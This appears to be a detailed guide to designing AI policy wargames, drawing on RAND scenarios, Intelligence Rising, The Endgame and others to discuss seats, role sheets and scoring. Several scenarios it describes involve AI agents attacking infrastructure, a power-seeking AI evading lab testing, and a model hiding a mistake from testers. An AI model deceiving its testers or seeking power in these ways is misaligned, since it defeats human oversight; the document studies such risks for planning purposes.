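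The second turn made clear who was to blame but left the players few good options. All four groups wanted to strike back at the agents but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. All four also wanted a private channel to Beijing, set up before any such crisis. One group realised that the agents had probably compromised the communications it was counting on to coordinate the response. Two groups discussed what to ask of the public and couldn't agree. Some players thought citizens might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that citizens would wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery.

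Hiding the culprit only works if the players don't guess who it is. People who have accepted an invitation to an exercise on AGI will suspect an AI from the start, so organisers should at least keep a title like "Robot Insurgency" off the slides. They should also ask each player to write down whom they suspect before the discussion begins. Smith and colleagues don't report how many players suspected each culprit.

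Another RAND scenario, "Cyber Surprise", never reveals who is behind its cyberattacks. China has built LING MAO, an invented AI that finds and repairs software flaws, and American spies begin to lose access to Chinese networks. Over the next week, cyberattacks hit American banks, factories and telecoms, and Taiwan suffers major disruption just before a typhoon. The evidence points to Beijing without proving it. The newsletter post *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* reports that many players over six sessions argued for aggressive action, such as sabotaging the Chinese system, before the remaining access disappeared. Leaving the culprit unknown shows how people act under lasting doubt, while revealing it, as "Robot Insurgency" does, lets the group review the consequences its first advice would have had.

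### FlowGPT

Unlike the players in "Robot Insurgency", the ministers in the FlowGPT exercises knew from the start who was behind the attacks. But their government had funded FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a failure and harming a business the state had treated as a strategic asset. The ministers also had no independent way to test the model, so they relied on risk assessments from the developer, which had an incentive to play down the risks.

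A government that funds a company or buys its products can demand information and safeguards in return, but the ministers had no such leverage over the open-weight rival in the second turn. They had to think harder about protecting the targets, and found that they couldn't decide what to protect first because their agencies had no overall assessment of how exposed critical systems were.

The officials also debated whether to share intelligence on the threat only with trusted allies or more widely, possibly even with adversaries. They wanted international arrangements that could start quickly, because negotiating during the crisis took too long. Shamir and colleagues report that participants preferred giving specific, practical advice to the people most at risk over issuing a general public warning or saying nothing.

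To write an inject like the open-weight rival, a designer has to predict the players' first solution and find the assumption it relies on. In a contest, it is better if another player's move makes that assumption false. Players who have spent an hour negotiating a pause may feel cheated if the facilitator announces a new model. If the Chinese AI company in the example exercise releases the model because the pause left it out, the players can see what they overlooked.

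The FlowGPT twist also shows how quickly a scenario can become outdated. RAND published its findings on 1 July 2026. That same month, Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) noted that American and Chinese companies had both released extremely powerful systems within a fortnight, and argued that Britain shouldn't copy any new American restrictions because banning Chinese open-weight models would hurt smaller British firms. Officials who play FlowGPT now will probably expect a powerful open-weight rival. A new version could include one from the start and use the second turn for something else.

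### Plan A and Optimal China

Two variants of the AI Futures exercise made one government more worried about AI and more competent. In the first, similar to "Plan A" in *AI 2040*, the American administration is much more worried and competent than the organisers expect the real one to be, and it leads an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible. The project presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a forecast, and Semafor describes it as a call for the United States and China to cooperate on a temporary pause. In the second variant, "Optimal China", the Chinese government is the worried and competent one. It wants to prevent an AI catastrophe but also refuses to accept American dominance in AI. Players in the other human roles act as they think the real actors would.

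The humans achieved their pause and won easily in the Plan A run, while the AIs won easily in the Optimal China run.

Someone who played in both attributed this to bargaining power. The United States had more computing power and more influence abroad. When the United States offered a pause, China would probably have lost the race by refusing, so almost any deal that gave China a share of the benefits was attractive. When China wanted the pause, the Americans could refuse and stay ahead. China couldn't even win over economic partners such as Brazil, which were afraid to oppose Washington. The game also began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time to catch up. Kokotajlo thought China could have played more boldly, and he wanted to try the variant again.

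Two runs can show that an outcome is possible and suggest a reason for it, but they can't show how often it would happen. If the change of government made no difference and each game was a coin toss, two runs would still end in opposite ways half the time. With five runs of each variant, all five of one would end one way and all five of the other the opposite way by chance only about once in 500 attempts.

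The AI's goals, which are drawn at random, could also explain the difference. In Optimal China, the AI turned out to be very power-seeking. The labs missed this because they mainly tested for flagrant misbehaviour, which this AI avoided. With a more harmless AI, humans might have won despite the same diplomatic failure.

An alternative conditions game, in Bartels's sense, would help separate these explanations. The post *Wargaming AGI Development* mentions such games in the military, in which one group plays with current capabilities and another with new ones. An AI exercise could keep the start date and the AI's goals fixed and change only which government is cautious. A further run could test the bargaining explanation by keeping China cautious but giving it as much computing power as the United States. If Washington then accepted a pause, the bargaining explanation would look much stronger,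 though ruling out luck would still take several runs.

Using different scenarios helps test whether players' concerns depend on the details of one story. RAND's *Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* combines 26 games played between June 2025 and February 2026. A concern that comes up in all five scenarios is probably not tied to any one of them. But because the scenarios differ in many ways at once, comparing them can't show which assumption changed the players' minds.

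### Keeping the scenario credible

If a player who works at a lab points out during the briefing that the scenario's "future" AI came out last month, other players will doubt the rest of the scenario too. The first safeguard is to put a date and source next to every assumption. CFG, for instance, gives April 2025 as the cutoff for its scenarios. "Robot Insurgency" takes place in late 2025 or early 2026, so anyone who runs it unchanged today is setting it in the past. The Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance starts its version of the AI Futures exercise later, in January 2028, with an AI that works like a remote employee.

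As a second protection, the designer should recheck every assumption about two weeks before play, ideally with someone who uses the newest models every day, and ask whether it has already happened and whether it could still happen by the start date. If the AI in the scenario already exists, the designer can usually make it more capable without changing the players' decision.

Assumptions about the rest of the world need the same check. At the end of NATO's 2026 cyber exercise, senior official Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe said that the time between finding a software flaw and exploiting it, which can be years, could shrink to hours or even minutes. A scenario that gives defenders a month to repair a flaw may no longer convince a security expert.

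The third protection is to prepare a slower and a faster variant. A good starting point is CIGI's five possible paths for AI, in which progress stalls, plateaus, continues fast, accelerates or becomes exponential. Even a stall would give players plenty to work with, because CIGI expects society to change enormously as it adopts existing systems.

The example exercise measures progress by the longest software project that AI can usually finish alone. At the start, that is a project that would take a skilled engineer one week. The slower and main variants use the two doubling times from the Paris Peace Forum paper, and the faster variant uses an invented one.

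| | Slower | Main | Faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project length doubles every | 8 months | 4.7 months | 3 months |
| Longest project after 15 months | under 4 weeks | about 9 weeks | 32 weeks |
| Main pressure on players | jobs and misuse | the race between labs | loss of control |

The organisers choose a variant after the final check and keep it throughout play. If they changed the speed during play, every plan the players had made would rest on a false assumption. The slower variant also suits a sceptical group, which may otherwise spend the first turn arguing about whether the scenario is possible.

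### The opening briefing of the example exercise

The facilitator reads this aloud to all the players:

> It is 1 July 2027. The same leaders are in office as today, and the world is as you know it except as described below. The best AI systems can finish software projects that would take a skilled engineer a week, and they do much of the research inside the labs that build them. The leading American lab is three months ahead of its American rival and six months ahead of the best Chinese company. Nobody can reliably tell whether these systems will still follow instructions as they improve. This morning, a newspaper reported that the leading lab's newest system had hidden a mistake from its testers. The lab has not commented.

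The shared scenario contains only what everyone in the story could know. Private information goes on the role sheets. The leading lab's sheet says that the newspaper report is accurate and that the lab has a stronger model it hasn't announced. The US government's sheet mentions a rumour about that model, and the Chinese government's sheet doesn't mention it. Only the person playing the AI character learns what the AI wants.

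## Choosing which governments, companies and civil society groups get a seat

The example exercise has eleven seats, but many more organisations have a stake in advanced AI. While developing Intelligence Rising, Avin and colleagues found that their list of relevant actors kept growing, until it included governments, militaries, artists, environmentalists and criminals. A designer therefore needs a stricter test than having a stake, and a useful one is whether an actor can change what the others can do within the period the exercise covers.

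The American government passes this test easily, because it can stop chip exports within days and leave a Chinese lab short of computing power. A university that opens a school of AI safety fails, because no player will have to change plans in response during a fifteen-month exercise, though the school may matter a great deal in ten years. To apply the test, the designer can write down two moves the actor could make in the first half of the exercise and, for each, name a player whose options it would change. If the designer can't think of two, the person in the seat will probably struggle to find them as well.

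An actor without a seat can still appear in the exercise. If players are likely to want something from it, the facilitator plays it and responds to their requests. If it only does one thing, as when a court rules on a lawsuit, an inject is enough.

An actor may merit a seat in one exercise but not in another. In Tsunami, RAND's game about relations between states, national leaders make the decisions. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) describes Breakwater, a game about when a competitor in the AI race might use cyberattacks or military force to slow its rival. A trade union could hardly influence that decision in time, but it would matter a good deal in an exercise about job losses.

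### Who has a seat in four existing exercises

In their free-form games, Avin and colleagues tried roles that included health departments, weapons makers, think tanks and the United Nations. For the structured version, they kept only two governments and two companies, because they wanted to study how US-China relations affect the technology and how states deal with their own corporate champions.

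*Contrary Sim*, a game from Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm, is set in the world of *AI 2027* and divides the players into five teams. It includes a third political power but leaves out the press and the public.

| Exercise | Governments | Companies and investors | Civil society, press and public | AI character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising (2020 version) | US, China | Alphabet, Tencent | none | no |
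| AI Futures exercise (Montréal version) | US, China | one leading lab, with separate roles for its leadership and safety team | press and public as one role | yes |
| The Endgame | US, China | OpenAI, Anthropic and others; "Capital" | "The Public" | yes |
| Contrary Sim | US, China, a coalition of the EU, UK and allies | a leading lab and a safety-focused rival | none | no |

All four exercises include the United States, China and at least one leading lab, but they differ on nearly all the other seats. The AI Futures exercise doesn't have a fixed list, since another run of it added Europe and the AI safety community.

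Avin and colleagues considered it a shortcoming that their game shows AI only from the viewpoint of powerful actors. They noted that other role-plays have built empathy by putting players in marginalised positions. A designer who wants to build empathy should ignore the test and include a role that can't change much, such as a town that is about to lose its main employer. The player needs to know in advance that the role has little influence, or they will think they are playing badly.

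### Europe, middle powers and Taiwan

The Endgame originally had an EU team, but its players reportedly found little to do, and the team was gone by the Berkeley playtest. The other teams probably didn't need anything from the EU. In a scenario about a race between American and Chinese labs, they can ignore it for the whole game. A lack of powers can't fully explain the problem, because the game let every team announce more or less whatever it liked.

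The EU had more to do in an exercise that the nonprofit Sentient Futures ran in Warsaw in September 2025. Nineteen leaders of the animal movement played governments, companies and campaigners. In the scenario, China was exporting chicken from farms that used AI to manage caged birds. When the EU blocked the imports on regulatory grounds, China offered a cage-free version to get into the market. Later, China made a deal with the EU for chip components. So the EU deserves a seat when another player needs its market, its components or its agreement to a deal, and the designer can write that need into the scenario.

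Contrary Research strengthened the EU's seat by adding Britain and other allies to it. The team has the EU's AI Act and the authority to regulate, but limited computing power and no leading labs, so it has to work through standards and coalitions. The game covers about two years, which gives regulation some time to have an effect. But the merger means Britain can't make its own deal with Washington, a scenario a European official might well want to see.

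For a mainly European group, setting the whole scenario in Europe is probably better than improving one seat in an American scenario. RAND ran 17 games in Europe or with European scenarios between October 2025 and February 2026. It also lists a scenario about energy on the Korean Peninsula alongside one about European energy.

A single middle power seldom passes the test, as Brazil's fear of opposing Washington in the AI Futures exercise suggests. A game designer who played The Endgame still wanted more states, arguing that designers who include only two rivals are already half assuming a fight. A small group of powers with shifting alliances leaves more room for other endings. In a twelve-person exercise, though, each extra government takes a player from another role. One seat for a bloc of middle powers is a fair compromise if the exercise is about a treaty. Otherwise, the facilitator can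 play them.

Taiwan is a harder case, because everyone needs its chips but its government may have few decisions to make until a crisis reaches it. Taiwan can also become more important during play. In the run with a cautious China, missile strikes destroyed data centres and removed much of the world's computing power, which made one month of Taiwanese chip production a much larger share of what remained. The facilitator plays Taiwan in the example exercise, and should decide beforehand what its government would accept, refuse and ask for. An exercise about an invasion of Taiwan needs a Taiwanese player from the start.

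### Labs, chip makers and investors

The leading lab always gets a seat. A trailing lab gets one if it is close enough to overtake a leader that pauses, or if it can do something the leader can't undo, such as releasing a powerful model for anyone to download. The example exercise has one trailing lab of each kind, the American rival and the Chinese company. Labs further back can appear in injects.

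A second lab adds more to the exercise if its problems differ from the first lab's. Contrary Research's leading lab has the best models but faces impatient investors, regulators and an alignment problem it can't fully solve. The rival has the government's trust and possibly a breakthrough in understanding how AI systems work internally, but it is running out of money. The rival's players must decide whether to give up some caution for revenue, while the leader's players worry about nationalisation.

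*No Man's Land*, a game by the venture capital firm Lux Capital about how the American military buys AI, gives five of its eight seats to company heads. They come from a viral consumer app, business software, a university, defence work and the open-source movement. Five companies make sense when the players are competing for government contracts, but in a twelve-person exercise about an international race they would leave too few people for the governments.

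Chip makers pass the test but can be dull to play. The game designer doubted that anyone would enjoy playing TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips, because its goals would be to make chips, perhaps expand abroad and avoid being caught in a Chinese attack. The designer suggested that the organisers play it instead. In the example exercise, a language model plays the chip manufacturer, so no human has to take a dull role.

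The Endgame's "Capital" team had three people sharing one pool of money. The designer liked having investors in the game but thought they should act separately. One might sell shares in Google to buy into OpenAI, while another with less money looks for military AI companies, and each stake would give its owner some say in the company's decisions. This could work well with forty players, but with twelve, investors matter mainly because they put pressure on the labs. The facilitator can apply that pressure by telling a chief executive that the next round of funding depends on a product launch.

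### The public, the press and organised groups

Three people played "The Public" in The Endgame. For two rounds they complained and worried, and then they tried to overthrow the US government. The game ended without settling whether they had succeeded.

The designer blamed the structure of the game, which treated every team as the same kind of actor. A government can make a decision and carry it out, but a whole population can't meet and agree on a plan. People mostly influence events by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The game had no rules for these actions, so the players representing the population had few options besides complaining or starting a revolution.

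After the playtest, the designer proposed several remedies that were still untested. One is to replace "The Public" with named leaders, such as a labour leader, a human rights leader and an anti-AI leader, who each influence particular groups of people. This suits a small exercise best, because a labour leader can threaten a strike in the first turn and call it off in the second in exchange for a concession.

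Designers could also let many spectators play the public. Each could have a vote and a little money, and could found a company or join an extremist group. This would add some of the disorder of real politics, and governments and labs would have to keep the public's support. This needs a large event and someone to count the votes, so it is a poor choice for a closed session with officials.

The third proposal borrows from *Watch the Skies!*, a megagame in which one player runs a global news network, interviews the other players and writes a bulletin every hour. Players then learn about events from each other as well as from the facilitator, and they have a reason to leak, lie and hold press conferences. A reporter under time pressure will make mistakes, which is realistic, but the facilitator should correct any that would confuse players about the basic state of the world, such as which lab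 is ahead.

The Montréal community combines the press and the public in one role, and the example exercise does the same. Writing the news gives this player something to do from the first turn. But one person could print an accusation and then announce that the whole country believes it, so in the example exercise the player chooses what to publish and suggests how the public might react, and the facilitator decides the actual reaction.

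The public doesn't need a player if the exercise is about how a government handles unrest. In seven games of RAND's "Societal Warfare" scenario, players acted as government policymakers while China exploited Americans' anger over AI, job losses and safety, and then physically attacked AI infrastructure. Players concluded that the Chinese messages worked because people already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because the messages were convincing. But nobody played the public, so this is evidence of what policymakers expect the public to believe. The games also turned up a group that might deserve a seat next time, state and local officials, who may face such a campaign before Washington does. Players worried that these officials would have no clear line of communication to the federal agencies.

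Unions qualify for a seat when a strike or a refusal to use AI would hold up another player. Safety organisations qualify if they have evidence, access to models or the attention of ministers. In the game Adler played, one person represented the entire AI safety ecosystem. The megagame proposals raise concerns about such a seat because many players would come from safety organisations themselves, and suggest using it for the organisers. This is less of a problem when the players are officials and business leaders. The example exercise puts safety researchers in the civil society coalition, where they have to agree on priorities with people who care more about jobs or privacy.

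### Exercises about civil society itself

Sentient Futures ran a version of the AI Futures exercise in Warsaw to find out whether the animal advocacy movement's strategies would survive rapid AI progress and international tension. The exercise was set in January 2029. Besides governments and labs, the seats included meat producers, companies developing alternatives to meat, animal advocates, their funders and the media. Because these groups had separate seats instead of a single one for civil society, the advocates could lose their funding or find allies inside an industry.

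Most of the campaigners' usual methods failed. They ran huge campaigns in several African regions against the Chinese farming system, but consumers cared more about cheap, available chicken. An undercover investigation in China also failed. The United States banned cultivated meat by executive order in the first round, which stalled the industry there for the rest of the game. Later, some organisations lost their tax-exempt status and major funders stopped supporting animal rights groups. A coalition the groups had formed early on then became essential.

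An actor can pass the inclusion test at the start of an exercise and fail it later. In one scenario, vegan employees at a large AI company went on strike over the use of its technology in animal farming. The strike worked for a short time, until the American labs announced AGI. The company could then replace the strikers, and the US government ordered it to fire them. A designer should therefore apply the test to later turns too. If an actor's influence will fade, the designer can warn the player to use it early or prepare a second role for them. Sometimes, though, the group is there to learn how that influence disappears.

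Sentient Futures had run an earlier version of the scenario, and both runs ended with the United States and China close to war and animal welfare pushed aside. This may be a fair warning to the movement, but it is also what one would expect from a game adapted from an exercise about an AI race, with the same great powers in it. The organisers said that next time they would make players aim more of their actions at animals. All 19 players came from the movement, including those who played governments and labs, so the crackdown on campaigners partly reflects how campaigners expect governments to behave. One participant thought the animal organisations had been badly unprepared and that such games would be more useful for testing a strategy they already had.

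The great powers are less central in RAND's "Business and Civil Society" scenario, in which players take the roles of business and civil society leaders. They consider what they can do themselves if the government is too slow, rather than what the government should do.

Cibralic and colleagues list actions feasible under existing laws and market conditions, which a designer can turn into moves. A company that uses AI could name an executive responsible for it, keep a list of where it uses AI and make sure a person can overrule the system in important cases. Employers and unions could plan how to retrain and redeploy workers. Professional bodies and community groups could give people information they trust. None of this would stop a rogue superintelligence, so the scenario needs to involve a problem these groups can affect, such as a wave of layoffs or a faulty system that thousands of companies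 use.

It is hard to tell whether players in business and civil society roles notice different things from players in government roles. RAND combined its findings from this scenario with those from one about an economic crisis. Players worried, for example, that income tax revenue would shrink just as more people needed public support, and that a few AI companies could become as powerful as governments. The main recommendations are addressed to policymakers, though some players spent their two hours as business or civil society leaders. An organiser who wants to know what these seats add should record those players' ideas separately.

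### Splitting a seat between people who disagree

When two or three people share a seat, the designer can let them act as one or give them different jobs. In the structured version of Intelligence Rising, each government had a president and a defence minister, and each company had a chief executive and a head of its AI lab. Avin and colleagues saw stable alliances form between these roles, including between the heads of rival AI labs. This couldn't have happened if the players for each company had acted as one.

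Splitting a seat makes sense when a disagreement inside the organisation could change what it does. The Montréal game separates a lab's leadership from its safety team, possibly for this reason. If the safety team suspects that the newest model is deceiving them, the leadership has to decide whether the suspicion justifies a delay. In Adler's game, the US president and the chief of staff were separate players. In the exercise by the Institute for Security and Technology, players representing separate American agencies ran into conflicting priorities and blind spots.

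Lux Capital didn't let players take the role of president. In its scenario, a television comedian has won the White House by promising to replace every federal worker with AI. A real comedian played him at the first event, and the players, who included a congressional liaison, a budget director and a defence official, had to deal with the promise. Keeping the leader's role from the players works well if the exercise is about the people who carry out a leader's decisions, because the organisers control how reasonable the leader is.

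Splitting a seat among several players takes extra time, because they have to negotiate with each other before they can deal with anyone else. In the example exercise, one person in each seat has the final say and submits the move. The others can each do at least one thing without that person's permission. Both American labs have a chief executive and a head of safety, so the two heads of safety can warn each other without their bosses knowing. The US government has a president, a national security adviser and a commerce secretary, who oversees chip exports. The Chinese government has a top leader and a technology minister.

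### What goes on a role sheet

A role sheet tells players who they are, what they want, what they can and can't do, and what they know that others don't. It should fit on one page, because people will read it during the briefing. Contrary Research covers each team's powers, main weakness and what counts as winning in a few sentences. Lux Capital's sketches describe a person's history, and most end with a dilemma. A dilemma is more useful than a long biography because it gives the player a decision to make. In one sketch, the head of a defence start-up knows how to sell to the government but needs the larger sums available in the private sector.

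Some seats need more explanation than others. Avin and colleagues found that most players had some idea of an American president's goals and powers, but not those of the head of a technology company or an AI lab. Civil society probably needs at least as much explanation, since its powers are less obvious than a government's. The sheet should also include a decision for the first turn, so that the player doesn't have to wait as "The Public" did.

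This is the sheet for the civil society coalition in the example exercise:

> You lead a coalition of consumer groups, digital rights campaigners, professional bodies and independent AI safety researchers in the United States and Europe. You have little money and no official power, but journalists return your calls and many people trust you more than they trust the labs. You want binding safety rules for the most powerful AI systems and protection for people who lose their jobs to AI. Your members disagree about which matters more, and some will leave if you neglect either aim for two turns. You can publish research, organise protests and boycotts, brief legislators, and take a lab or a government to court, which usually takes two turns to rule. You can also ask insurers, pension funds and large customers to insist on safety conditions before they deal with a lab. You can't examine a lab's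 systems unless the lab or one of its employees helps you. You can't call a strike, but the trade union federation can. Only you know that an engineer at the leading American lab has contacted one of your members. The engineer says that the mistake in this morning's newspaper was not the first and has documents to prove it, but wants a lawyer and a promise of anonymity before sharing them. Your first-turn decision is whether to help the engineer and whom to tell. The European Commission is your most likely ally. The rival lab may also want to help you, for its own reasons.

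The designer can test a sheet by giving it to someone who hasn't seen the scenario and asking what they would do first. If they have no idea, the sheet needs a clearer problem or more usable powers. Before some early games of Intelligence Rising, the facilitator met each player for 15 to 30 minutes to work out the role together. With twelve players that would take three to six hours, so it makes sense to save these conversations for players who have unfamiliar roles or will be alone in their seat.

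## Balancing the seats: powers, resources and goals

The aim in balancing the seats is to give every player a decision that matters in every turn. A decision matters if the player could sensibly choose either way and the choice changes what someone else can do. A clear role sheet doesn't guarantee this, because players can know who they are and still have nothing to do in the third turn. In a board game, balance usually means that everyone starts with about the same chance of winning, but a realistic exercise should reflect real differences in power. The US government is more powerful than a coalition of consumer groups, and rules that made them equal would teach players something false.

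RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), an interview with the researcher Yuna Wong, describes a game with very unequal seats. One player runs the US Department of Defense and decides where to place forces and how to modernise them, while others can play China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. North Korea has a much smaller budget than the US, but the American player can't prepare for everything at once, so the North Korean player can look for whatever the Americans have neglected. Wong's first requirement for a good game is that participants find it easy to be active, and this is possible for a player in a weak seat as well as one in a strong seat.

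Inequality between players becomes a problem when it decides the outcome in advance. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* gives the example of a crisis game that starts with China's leaders committed to war and their forces fully mobilised, while American forces are out of position and American politicians are divided. China always wins such a game, and the players' decisions reveal little except how the designer set it up. An exercise on AI has the same flaw if the leading lab starts so far ahead that it would keep its lead however cautiously it acted.

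The example exercise has seven seats with human players and lasts five turns, so the players make 35 decisions. Before the first playtest, the designer can draw a table with a row for each seat and a column for each turn, and try to write a decision in each cell. The entries for later turns will be guesses, but an empty row is a good sign that the player in that seat will be bored.

### The rules of Intelligence Rising

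Most decisions in Intelligence Rising come from a few rules. *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a set of slides for its players, explains a version in which teams play the United States, China, Alphabet (Google's parent company) or the Chinese technology company Tencent. Each turn, a team makes two moves and assigns its AI researchers, called *talent*, to projects. Teams also have points in four kinds of power: hard (military), soft, cyber and budget. One online game, with Gruetzemacher as facilitator and five players, illustrates how people respond to these rules.

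The limit of two moves forces teams to set priorities. An American team that wants to subsidise chip factories, negotiate with Beijing and investigate Alphabet has to postpone one of them. The limit can also leave a team with no moves when something unexpected happens. In the online game, the Americans learned late in a turn that Alphabet was working towards AGI, in breach of an international agreement they had sponsored. They had already used both moves and, with two minutes left, didn't think to ask for an exception.

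At least one of a team's two moves each turn must be public, so the other teams always see something they can respond to. Teams can still deceive each other, but only slowly, because they get at most one secret move per turn. The person playing China, for example, began secretly building up cyber power in the first turn while keeping up friendly diplomacy.

Players assign talent to projects on a technology tree. A basic language technology, for example, unlocks a paper that adds one unit of talent, a product that adds a point of budget, and automated propaganda, a capability that adds a point of soft power. A government may prefer the propaganda, while a company short of money needs the product. Alphabet spent one turn of the online game on products to rebuild its budget. Avin and colleagues made talent scarce to study competition and because they thought the tension would push players towards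 more creative solutions.

Scarcity also makes players feel what they give up by racing. In the 2020 version of the game, a team rolled one die for each unit of talent on a project. Suppose a five or six counts as a success, as in the slides, and a project needs only one success. A team that puts one unit on each of three projects has a 33% chance of finishing each, and finishes one on average. If it puts all three units on AGI, its chance of getting AGI this turn rises to 70%, but it does no safety research and develops no products.

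Teams have to assign all their talent every turn, so a team that wants to pause has to move its researchers to safety work. The agreement in the online game was largely a promise to do that. The rule is reasonably realistic, since a lab is unlikely to pay its researchers to sit idle. But some real proposals would shut down projects altogether, so an exercise about pauses should probably also let teams send researchers home.

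Four kinds of power let teams be strong in different ways. Alphabet has no army, but it can use soft power to attract researchers, as it did in the online game by marketing itself as a responsible company. A team can also spend its budget to strengthen its other powers, so a rich company can buy influence it didn't have at the start.

All the teams also share a global stability score. An earlier version called it "world chaos" and used it to track the side effects of AI, including how hype can distract governments from inequality or climate change. The shared score gives rivals only a modest reason to cooperate, because a team that releases a destabilising product keeps the whole benefit but splits the damage with three others. It may well keep releasing such products until the score is close to zero.

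Elections take some control away from the strongest seat. After Alphabet's breach became public, the facilitator had a populist win the American presidency. The American players later wanted to submit to Chinese leadership to avoid a catastrophe. The facilitator gave this a very low chance of success because of the populist president, and the roll failed. Players who have experienced this will probably pay more attention to voters next time.

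Under the rules in the slides, a team wins if one of its powers stays three points above the next highest for a full turn. It also wins if it safely develops AGI or "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of specialised systems that can together do what an AGI could. Everyone loses if global stability reaches zero, or if anyone develops either technology without enough safety work.

The three-point rule encourages players to accumulate power even when they have no use for it. China started the online game with five points of cyber power and the United States with four. Two more points would put China three ahead if nobody else moved, which is partly why the player chose cyber. A leader has to stay ahead for a full turn, so the other players had one turn's warning, and they panicked. The United States let Alphabet break the agreement so that it could work on cyber weapons, and Alphabet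 used the opening to pursue AGI. China then attacked Alphabet's headquarters, the United States retaliated with nuclear weapons, and China won. Real governments also fear a rival's lead, so it is hard to tell how much of this escalation came from international politics and how much from the scoring rule.

Shared defeat should discourage such gambles, but its effect depends on how much worse players think it is than a rival's victory. Suppose a team is certain to lose to a rival unless it rushes to AGI, and the rush has a probability *p* of ending safely. If the team values its own victory at 1, a shared defeat at 0 and the rival's victory at *v*, it should rush whenever *p* is greater than *v*. If players think a rival's victory is as bad as shared defeat, *v* is 0 and they should take any gamble, however poor the odds. If *v* is 0.8, they should rush only when they are more than 80% sure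 of success.

The rules don't give players a value for *v*. One American player realised too late that another team's victory was better than everyone's defeat, and wished for a version of the game that all teams could win together.

### Unlimited moves and private scores

The Endgame had no scores and no limit on moves, so it was hard for players to tell whether they could build chip factories in the Texas desert and still do something else that turn. Without limits, a seat's power depends on how much the facilitator will allow and how confident the player is, because a player who announces five actions gets more done than one who announces one.

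The game designer who wrote about the Berkeley playtest wanted five resources to limit what teams could do: chip manufacturing, infrastructure, computing power, talent and capital. That might work in a megagame with a large staff, but the example exercise has eleven seats, so its staff would have to keep 55 numbers up to date. Players may also stop thinking about anything the numbers don't cover, though Avin and colleagues found that some players happily worked around the research rules by inventing products or founding new organisations.

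A designer can limit how much a seat does without listing what it may do. In the example exercise, every seat gets two moves of any kind per turn and may keep one secret. Talking and making deals don't count as moves. The organisers track only two numbers, computing power and public approval of the US government.

Contrary Research gives players more numbers but hides most of them. Each team has four scores from 0 to 100. A language model updates them after every turn, and the players see changes such as +12 or −8. Nobody sees another team's scores until the end, so a team that is doing badly can bluff. Each team makes one to three secret moves a turn. It also has a hidden personal objective, which everyone learns at the end and may explain decisions that looked irrational.

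Private scores suit unequal seats because a weak team can still do well by its own standards. But in Contrary, the team with the highest combined score wins, so scores have to be comparable across teams. If Europe's scores are easier to improve than China's, the European team starts with a hidden advantage.

Hidden objectives need care when the players are officials. If a player wrecks a treaty because of a secret goal that no real government would have, the others learn nothing about treaties. A good hidden objective is one the real actor might conceal, such as a lab's plan to sell itself before its money runs out.

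### Whether anyone should be able to win

The game designer considered leaving victory conditions out of a successor to The Endgame and letting the simulation run. That seemed more scientific, but the designer thought players needed some way to win to enjoy themselves. The alternative was to give each side its own victory conditions, with everyone else losing if the AI achieved its goal.

Goals also help players who don't know their role. In Contrary's game, the rival lab has to prove, without going bankrupt, that safe AI can succeed commercially, so an official who has never worked in a company can quickly understand the job. The student game *AGI development role playing game* gives every group goals, resources for pursuing them, and weaknesses. When goals clash, players start negotiating without prompting from the facilitator. In Contrary's game, for example, the American team wants to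 keep its lead in AI and the Chinese team wants to close the gap in computing power.

Using teams' goals to decide a winner creates problems. As the game designer recognised, it makes little sense to declare the owner of the most data centres the winner if superintelligence threatens everyone's survival. A combined score also requires someone to decide how much economic growth makes up for a war. And if players know which turn is the last, a team that is slightly behind has a strong incentive to break its promises in the final half-hour, when nobody can retaliate. This incentive is unrealistic, because governments rarely face a point after which their actions have no consequences.

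For students or a conference audience, these distortions may be acceptable if they make the exercise more exciting. They matter more with officials, who could go home thinking that the winning strategy was the right policy. They matter most in research, because the researcher can't tell whether a player broke a treaty out of fear or for the points.

Players can have goals without anyone winning. In the free-form version of Intelligence Rising, players tried to bring about a world that suited their role, then judged in the debrief how well they had done. Avin and colleagues wanted players to be realistic but not too conservative. As a rule of thumb, about one move in ten should be one that the player thinks the real actor has only a 10% chance of making.

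Trade-offs inside a seat also keep players busy. Lux Capital makes all eight players in No Man's Land weigh pairs of aims, such as productivity and employment, or safety research and more capable AI. National leaders in RAND's Tsunami face problems at home as well as abroad, because they have to bring AGI into their own societies while coping with economic, military and cultural challenges. A designer can give a similar trade-off to a government that is losing the race. Even if it can't catch up with the leading lab, it still has to decide whether to let foreign AI into its hospitals and army, and the lab may badly want that contract.

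The example exercise has no winner. Each role sheet lists two aims that are hard to achieve together and ranks three possible endings. The civil society coalition's aims, for example, are safety rules and protection for workers. For the Chinese government, the best ending is an agreement that gives China a share in the most advanced AI, the second best is a safe American lead, and the worst is an AI that nobody controls. This ranking sets *v* well above zero. Some real leaders might rank the endings differently, and a designer who thinks so can change the sheet. To discourage last-minute betrayals, the facilitator announces before the fifth turn that each seat will have to say in the debrief what it would do in the following three months.

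### Computing power in the example exercise

The example exercise divides the world's computing power for AI into 100 units. If the US government merges the two American labs, the units move as follows:

| | Before the merger | After the merger |
|---|---|---|
| Leading US lab | 35 | 60 |
| Rival US lab | 25 | – |
| Chinese AI company | 20 | 20 |
| All others | 20 | 20 |
| Leading lab's advantage over the Chinese company | 1.75 to 1 | 3 to 1 |

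The merger changes the decisions of at least four seats, even though the total computing power stays the same. The merged lab could put 25 units into safety research and still have 35 for making its AI more capable, as many as the leading lab had before. An American president could therefore present the merger as a safety measure, and might sincerely believe it is one. The Chinese government faces a 3 to 1 disadvantage in computing power and can't check how the merged lab uses the extra 25 units. It has to decide whether to demand inspections, steal the lab's models or look for computing power elsewhere. If it persuaded the owners of half the remaining 20 units to rent them to the Chinese company, the ratio would fall to 2 to 1. The European Commission could try to prevent such a deal, or ask Washington for something in return for preventing it.

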